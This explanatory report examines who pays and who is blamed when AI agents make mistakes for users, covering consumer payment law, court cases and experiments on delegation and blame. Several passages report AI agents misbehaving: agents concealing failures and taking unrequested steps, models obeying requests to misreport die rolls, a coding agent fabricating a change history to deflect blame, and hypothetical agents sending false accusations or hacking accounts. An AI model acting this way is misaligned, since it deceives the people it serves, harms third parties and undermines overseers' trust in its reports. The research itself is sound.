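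The strength of a claim against the provider depends on how the user made the request. If the user chose "model A12" and "maximum $35" from the provider's own menu, the agent's purchase of a $60 filter would be hard to defend. Goodwin expects agents to comply with such choices unless the system malfunctions, and a malfunction does little to excuse the company that runs the system. If the user typed "replace my filter" and the agent guessed which one, the provider can say it did its best with an incomplete instruction. The user could answer that an agent with access to past orders should have looked up the previous filter.

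A disclaimer in the provider's terms may rule out the claim before anyone considers the wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all the responsibility on the user as unconscionable, or grossly unfair. Few people will go to court over $60 to find out. The law will probably develop through regulators or claims by businesses with large losses, and may stay unclear for households in the meantime.

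### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If the payer denies having authorized a payment, the bank has to prove otherwise, and a record that the card was used isn't necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If a card was lost or stolen, the payer may have to cover the first €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK. They may have to cover all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

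Someone who approved the $60 payment with a fingerprint has consented to it, but someone who had only given the agent standing permission to buy household supplies can argue that they never consented to this payment. That argument is stronger under the European rules than under Regulation E, because the European rules have no general exclusion for people who hand over access. The bank could reply that the standing permission was the consent, or that giving login details to software was grossly negligent. Neither the directive nor the UK regulations mention AI agents, so the outcome is uncertain.

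European and British shoppers have a simpler remedy, because they can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. A user there can return the filter without proving who made the mistake, unless it was sealed for hygiene reasons and has been opened. US federal law has no general equivalent. British credit card companies are also jointly liable when a shop breaks its contract or misdescribes goods, but only for items that cost more than £100, so the filter doesn't qualify.

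A new EU proposal would give users more control over the agent but wouldn't establish who pays for its mistakes. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. Chargeflow reports that Article 26 of the proposal covers AI agents that make contracts for consumers. When first using an agent, a consumer would choose whether to confirm all contracts, some contracts based on limits such as a maximum price, or none. A provider with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it and get the consumer's confirmation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions.

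### When the business uses the agent

The rules are much clearer when the agent works for the shop. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells UK businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law may have to pay a fine and compensate customers.

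A Canadian tribunal had already reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected this, found that Air Canada had negligently misinformed Moffatt, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

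Air Canada also pointed out that another page of its website had the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another. Target, by contrast, expects customers, under its terms, to check the assistant's work. The situations differ because Air Canada's chatbot gave information about the airline's own policy, while Target's assistant carries out the customer's request. But if a Target employee fetched the wrong filter from the shelf, few people would say the customer had authorized the mistake. The decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia doesn't bind an American court, but its reasoning would count against Target.

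The law treats a business and a consumer alike, since each answers for the agent it uses, but in practice the business is far better placed to prevent mistakes and cover losses. It can test its chatbot before release, read its instructions and correct it the same day. It can also negotiate a contract that makes the supplier pay for errors, and spread the remaining losses over thousands of sales. The user who ordered a filter can do none of this and has probably accepted the provider's terms as written.

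A consumer's agent is also a business's product, which weakens the asymmetry. In one of the CMA's examples, a comparison service whose AI agent finds deals for customers must make sure that its results are accurate and match what the customer asked for. A UK provider whose shopping agent regularly recommends the wrong model of filter could therefore face action from the CMA, whether or not any one customer can recover $60.

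### Who should bear the loss?

A sensible rule would put the loss on whoever can most cheaply prevent it, while making sure that someone can absorb it and that the facts are provable. No party is best placed on every count:

| | Prevent the mistake | Absorb the loss | Prove what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Can specify the model and price | Poorly | Has the request, if the provider's app keeps it |
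| Shop | Can state clearly what the filter fits | Depends on its size | Has the listing and the order |
| Provider | Can improve the agent or make it ask | Well, across many purchases | Has the request and the agent's steps |
| Bank | Can block a payment but can't see the filter | Well, across many customers | Has the amount and the payment checks |

The case for charging the provider is strongest where its software ignored a clear instruction. Suppose an agent makes a million purchases like this one a year and gets 1% of them wrong, at $60 each, for a total loss of $600,000. A compatibility check that costs $100,000 a year and halves the errors would prevent $300,000 of losses, so it is worth adding. A provider that pays for mistakes will add it, but one that pays nothing would gain only some goodwill by doing so. Few users would switch to a better agent, because their expected loss is only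 60 cents a purchase.

The same figure can be used to estimate what insurance might cost. Before the improvement, the provider could have covered every such error by adding 60 cents to each purchase, leaving aside administration and false claims. But false claims are a problem, because a user who regrets buying a filter can say that the agent misunderstood. Users who know that the provider will pay also have less reason to look up the model number.

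Making the user pay would be simple, encourage careful instructions and protect shops that did nothing wrong. But a user who wrote "model A12, no more than $35" has already been careful, and charging them $60 can't make them more careful. The argument for user liability is therefore much weaker when the request was precise.

Shops should bear the cost of misleading listings and of shipping goods that contradict a mandate they received. Charging them for other mistakes would punish the party that knows least about what went wrong. Large shops could pass the cost to the provider by contract, but Goodwin doubts that small ones have the bargaining power. Banks could easily absorb the loss, but Goodwin points out that they can also refuse to let customers use their cards with agents. They would have more reason to refuse if they had to pay for every wrong filter.

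American Express's terms are close to a workable compromise because they require a return first and then a check of the purchase against a recorded instruction. The company hasn't said how it will treat merchants or whether it will recover the money from providers. If it absorbs the losses, the customer gets the $60 back, but the provider has little more reason to fix the agent than before.

Whatever rule decides who pays, the provider usually holds the best record of the user's instruction. The provider should therefore have to produce that record in a dispute. If it can't, a court or bank should be willing to accept the user's version of the instruction. Otherwise a provider could improve its chances of winning by keeping poor records.

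### Records a claimant needs

The evidence shops normally use in disputes is of little help when an agent placed the order. In an ordinary dispute, a shop can show that the order came from the customer's usual device and location after the customer had compared several products. Chargeflow explains that when an agent runs on its provider's computers, those details may belong to the provider instead. This may make it hard for an honest shop to prove that the order was genuine, or for an honest customer to prove that it was wrong.

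The user should collect different records for each claim:

| Claim against | What the user has to show | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The agent had no access or authority, or the user had withdrawn it | The permissions given to the agent, and any notice to the bank, with dates |
| Bank, over goods bought by credit card | The user did not accept the filter, or the shop did not deliver as agreed | Photographs of the unused filter, the return request and the shop's reply |
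| Shop | The listing was wrong, or the shop ignored a limit it received | The listing as it was on the day, the order confirmation and any signed mandate |
| Provider | The agent departed from its instructions | The original request, the limits in force, any approval screen and the agent's log |

These are worth saving promptly, because the shop may change the listing next week and Visa requires an order confirmation to stay available for only 120 days. The confirmation shows only what the agent bought. TinyFish notes that public dispute guides have no field for the user's instructions or for how the agent interpreted them, so the user may have to attach the original request and explain in a sentence how the purchase differs from it.

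The agent's log may not be enough by itself. If the log entry is "selected compatible filter", a photograph of the old filter's model number beside the new one is better evidence of whether the filter was compatible.

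## Judging who is to blame

Whoever pays for a mistake isn't always to blame for it. If American Express ever refunds a customer for a $60 filter, it will pay for an error that it didn't make and couldn't have prevented. Or suppose a tenant tells an agent, "Get my deposit back from my landlord, whatever it takes", and the agent emails the landlord's employer, falsely accusing the landlord of theft. Even if the agent's provider compensates the landlord and the tenant pays nothing, the landlord may still think the tenant behaved badly.

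### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually say that people deserve blame only for what they could control and knew enough about. A tenant who personally writes the false accusation meets both conditions, but one who delegates the job didn't choose the words and may not see them until the landlord complains. Even the agent's report may not show what it did. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) found that agents facing obstacles such as broken tools concealed their failures and took unrequested steps without reporting them.

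But the tenant still chose to delegate, wrote "whatever it takes", and could have asked to see a draft. Instructions also affect results. In the experimental market in *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them as buyers and sellers, and the results differed systematically depending on who had written the instructions.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can justly be blamed. With an ordinary product, the manufacturer specifies how it will behave, and the user accepts responsibility for using it as specified. For example, someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

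A machine that learns from experience doesn't fit this arrangement, because neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that they miss an important meeting. The building's owner didn't make that decision. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but not that this passenger will get an elevator in time. The elevator learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Software agents also act out of their maker's sight, so the maker may not learn of a fault until much later.

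Unlike the elevator, most AI agents don't retrain themselves during a task. But their providers can't fully predict them either, because nobody wrote a rule for each thing they do.

The usual reply is that people still control how the agent is released and used. The provider decides how to test the agent, what it can do and when to release it. The principal decides which task to delegate, what limits to set and when to check the work. Either can deserve blame for choosing carelessly, even if they couldn't predict the particular error. Similarly, an owner who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even if the owner couldn't predict which child.

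Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. He adds that there may be no safer system to sell, and argues that society can't realistically do without learning machines. This is convincing for sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower, which no person could coordinate in real time, but much less so for buying a kettle, which the buyer could have ordered by hand in ten minutes.

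The reply narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Even if a provider tests an agent well and a user sets sensible limits, the agent may still make a rare mistake that nobody could reasonably have prevented, and then nobody deserves blame. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Society accepts the loss without blaming the technician. It can do the same for some agents' mistakes, and the law can still require a company to compensate the victim.

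### A clear limit and a careless instruction

The responsibility gap is smallest when an agent exceeds a clear limit. Suppose a user asks for "model A12, no more than $35" and the agent spends $60. The provider may be unable to explain why the agent overspent, but it didn't need to predict the failure to prevent it, because a hard cap would have blocked the payment. If the provider could have enforced a cap and didn't, it deserves most of the blame. The user deserves some only if they had reason to expect the problem, such as the agent overspending the week before.

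The tenant's instruction is different because "whatever it takes" invites the agent to go too far. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that negligence law depends on whether a person could foresee the harm. A user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, so the user might be responsible if the email is defamatory. The tenant could hardly have foreseen a false accusation of theft, but could have foreseen that the agent might put improper pressure on the landlord. The tenant deserves some blame for that, though less than for writing the lie personally. The provider also deserves some blame, because it knows that people exaggerate when they type and could have had the agent show the tenant the message before sending it.

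A user who leaves out a limit isn't always careless, since nobody can list every limit that matters. A fairer test is whether an ordinary person would have noticed the danger. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that evidence of an organization's negligent policies could also shift the balance of blame. If a letting agency allows its software agents to email strangers without review, its managers may deserve more blame than the clerk who typed the request.

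### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator who had little control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators estimated it from a tank, which stayed full. Plant managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters. Early headlines nevertheless blamed "human error".

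More recently, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber employed a safety driver to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the software first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and didn't warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted safety features that would probably have stopped it in time, but they were disabled while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the driver.

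The driver may have been partly to blame. She had looked down before the crash and may have been watching a video, although her job was to watch the road. But blaming only her overlooks the people who designed a job that required someone to sit idle for hours and then react in a fraction of a second.

An approval prompt can put an ordinary user in a similar position. Suppose an office worker approves 60 requests in an afternoon, and the 58th allows the agent to send a customer list to the wrong company. The log will record that the worker clicked "Allow", but the provider could have expected them to miss the mistake, since Anthropic's experiment showed that people rarely catch a dangerous request after dozens of prompts. The worker deserves more blame if the prompt named the file and the recipient, which would have given them a fair chance to stop the message, than if it said only "Allow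 this action?". They also deserve more blame if they had turned down a setting that would have shown fewer, more informative prompts, and less if their employer had required all 60.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that putting a "human in the loop" can shift blame onto that person. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, people may blame the nurse whose job was to check its advice. A click to approve an action can also make the user's part in it look larger than it was. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on automatic lane changes by clicking the turn signal, which would have left a record of a human decision even though the car had planned the manoeuvre.

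Operators don't always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses after indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced it to the manufacturer. A user who clicked "Allow" is in a weaker position, because the click suggests that they knew what would happen.

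Having even a narrow choice can make people feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions each time, and the software left one, two, four or all six available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The groups didn't differ significantly in how responsible they held the developer.

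A prompt with "Allow" and "Refuse" buttons also offers two choices, so it may make users feel responsible for actions they had no way to judge. Faas and colleagues call a choice that can't improve the outcome a "pseudo-choice". Their participants could also reject every action on the screen, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting everything couldn't save the drone. Misplaced guilt matters because, as Elish notes, people who think they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

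### Getting a lie without asking for one

The opposite danger is that people use an agent to avoid blame they deserve. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a standard measure of cheating in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

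In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways:

| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule stating what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples to train the program | About 50% |
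| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a program used it, and they cheated at similar rates.

The researchers' explanation is that people are reluctant to lie because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to state the lie, such as "if the roll is two, report six". Turning a dial toward profit can produce the same false report without the participant writing it down. They can then tell themselves or others that they wanted a good result and the machine decided how to get it.

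For the 15% figure, only people who set the dial all the way to accuracy counted as honest. Moving it one notch toward profit counted as partial cheating, though some people may not have thought about what that notch would do. However, the result held when the researchers relabelled the dial, and when they measured honesty by the numbers reported. The most anyone could gain by cheating was 25 cents, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave when thousands of dollars are at stake.

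The results were less dramatic when people instructed agents in ordinary language, as most now do. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI model. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about 25% of the instructions, close to the rate for written rules, and didn't ask for significantly more from the AI than from the human. Independent readers thought 40% of the instructions included a request to cheat. Part of the difference may come from people who hinted at cheating without asking for it outright. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do the right thing but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

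People and machines differed much more in how they responded to the instructions. The researchers paid other participants to carry them out, and gave the same instructions to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have since replaced. They repeated the test with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and reported their income, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. People obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully across the two games, while the models obeyed about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll game. The most effective safeguard was to add an explicit ban on the particular lie, such as misreporting die rolls, to the user's message, which only works if someone foresees that lie.

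A human assistant who hesitates forces the principal either to ask openly for the lie or to drop the idea, but a machine that simply complies does not. This matters for the knowledge condition because a principal can be vague on purpose to avoid learning how the agent gets its results. Such a principal deserves about as much blame as one who asked for the lie. The tenant who wrote "whatever it takes" in a moment of anger was only careless. The two can look the same from the outside, but someone who keeps getting surprisingly good results and never asks how is hard to excuse. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that make it easier for principals to claim ignorance.

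### How observers divide the blame

Being vague also seems to reduce the blame that other people assign. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American adults to read a short story, or *vignette*, in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. Each of about 160 people read one of three versions and rated the blame due to the user and to the AI from 0 to 100:

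| What led to the hacking | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to break into the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked it to "generate money quickly", and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The user only mentioned wanting money, and it chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Observers blamed the user who asked for quick money almost exactly as much as the one who asked for nothing. A principal who wants something improper therefore has reason to be vague, because vagueness is easier on the conscience and observers are more forgiving of it.

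A further experiment added the AI's developer to the story. Participants gave the developer about 78 points of blame if it had found the danger in testing and released the system anyway, and about 82 if it had skipped the tests. Adding the developer reduced blame for the user, especially when the request was vague, but hardly changed blame for the AI. Another version described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who made the vague request fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing differently. Investigators of real incidents should be wary of this effect, because listing more companies and components could make a careless user seem less to blame.

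Other experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether working with AI increases or reduces the blame on a person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which member was at fault. They assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This held even when participants imagined themselves as the human. The researchers suggest this happens because people see AI as less free to choose. They did not register their analysis plans in advance.

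Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found that people held a human less responsible as the AI did more of the work. Each of 300 adults read one of three stories about a legal recommendation that turned out badly. On a scale from 1 to 7, the human's responsibility averaged 5.56 when the AI only organized documents, 4.44 when it drafted a recommendation that the human could revise, and 3.87 when the human mostly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming. The AI's average responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The AI's role and the human's authority changed together across the stories, so the results can't show which mattered more.

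These results are compatible because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Liu and Li compared different amounts of AI involvement. An office worker who approves an agent's email might get less blame than one who wrote the email themselves, but more than one who approved a colleague's email.

Neither experiment covered shopping. The closest evidence is a survey by Forrester, a consultancy. Its *When things go wrong with a commerce task* reports that more than two in five consumers would blame the AI service for problems with a purchase. But answers about an imagined problem are weak evidence of what people would do after a real one.

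### What vignettes leave out

A vignette gives readers facts that people in a real dispute have to establish. Carro and Lagnado's story states that investigators confirmed what the user typed and that the AI chose hacking by itself. After a real incident, the user may remember the request differently, the provider may have deleted the log, and the agent's account may be false. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a coding agent that crashed a program and then produced a false history of changes that deflected blame from its work. Someone who trusted that history could have blamed an innocent colleague.

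The participants also had nothing at stake. A person whose savings are gone may be much angrier than someone rating a story about a fictional bank, and a user who fears losing their job has a strong reason to blame the software. Providers have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that the ratings may not match what people do in real life.

The way researchers ask about blame can also affect the answers. Participants who rate the user, the AI and the developer separately can give all three 80 points, but an employer must either dismiss someone or not. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people asked about an owner and their property together may compare the two, and might blame each more if asked about them separately. After a real loss, the injured person may know of only one party to blame, often the user whose name was on the order or the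 email.
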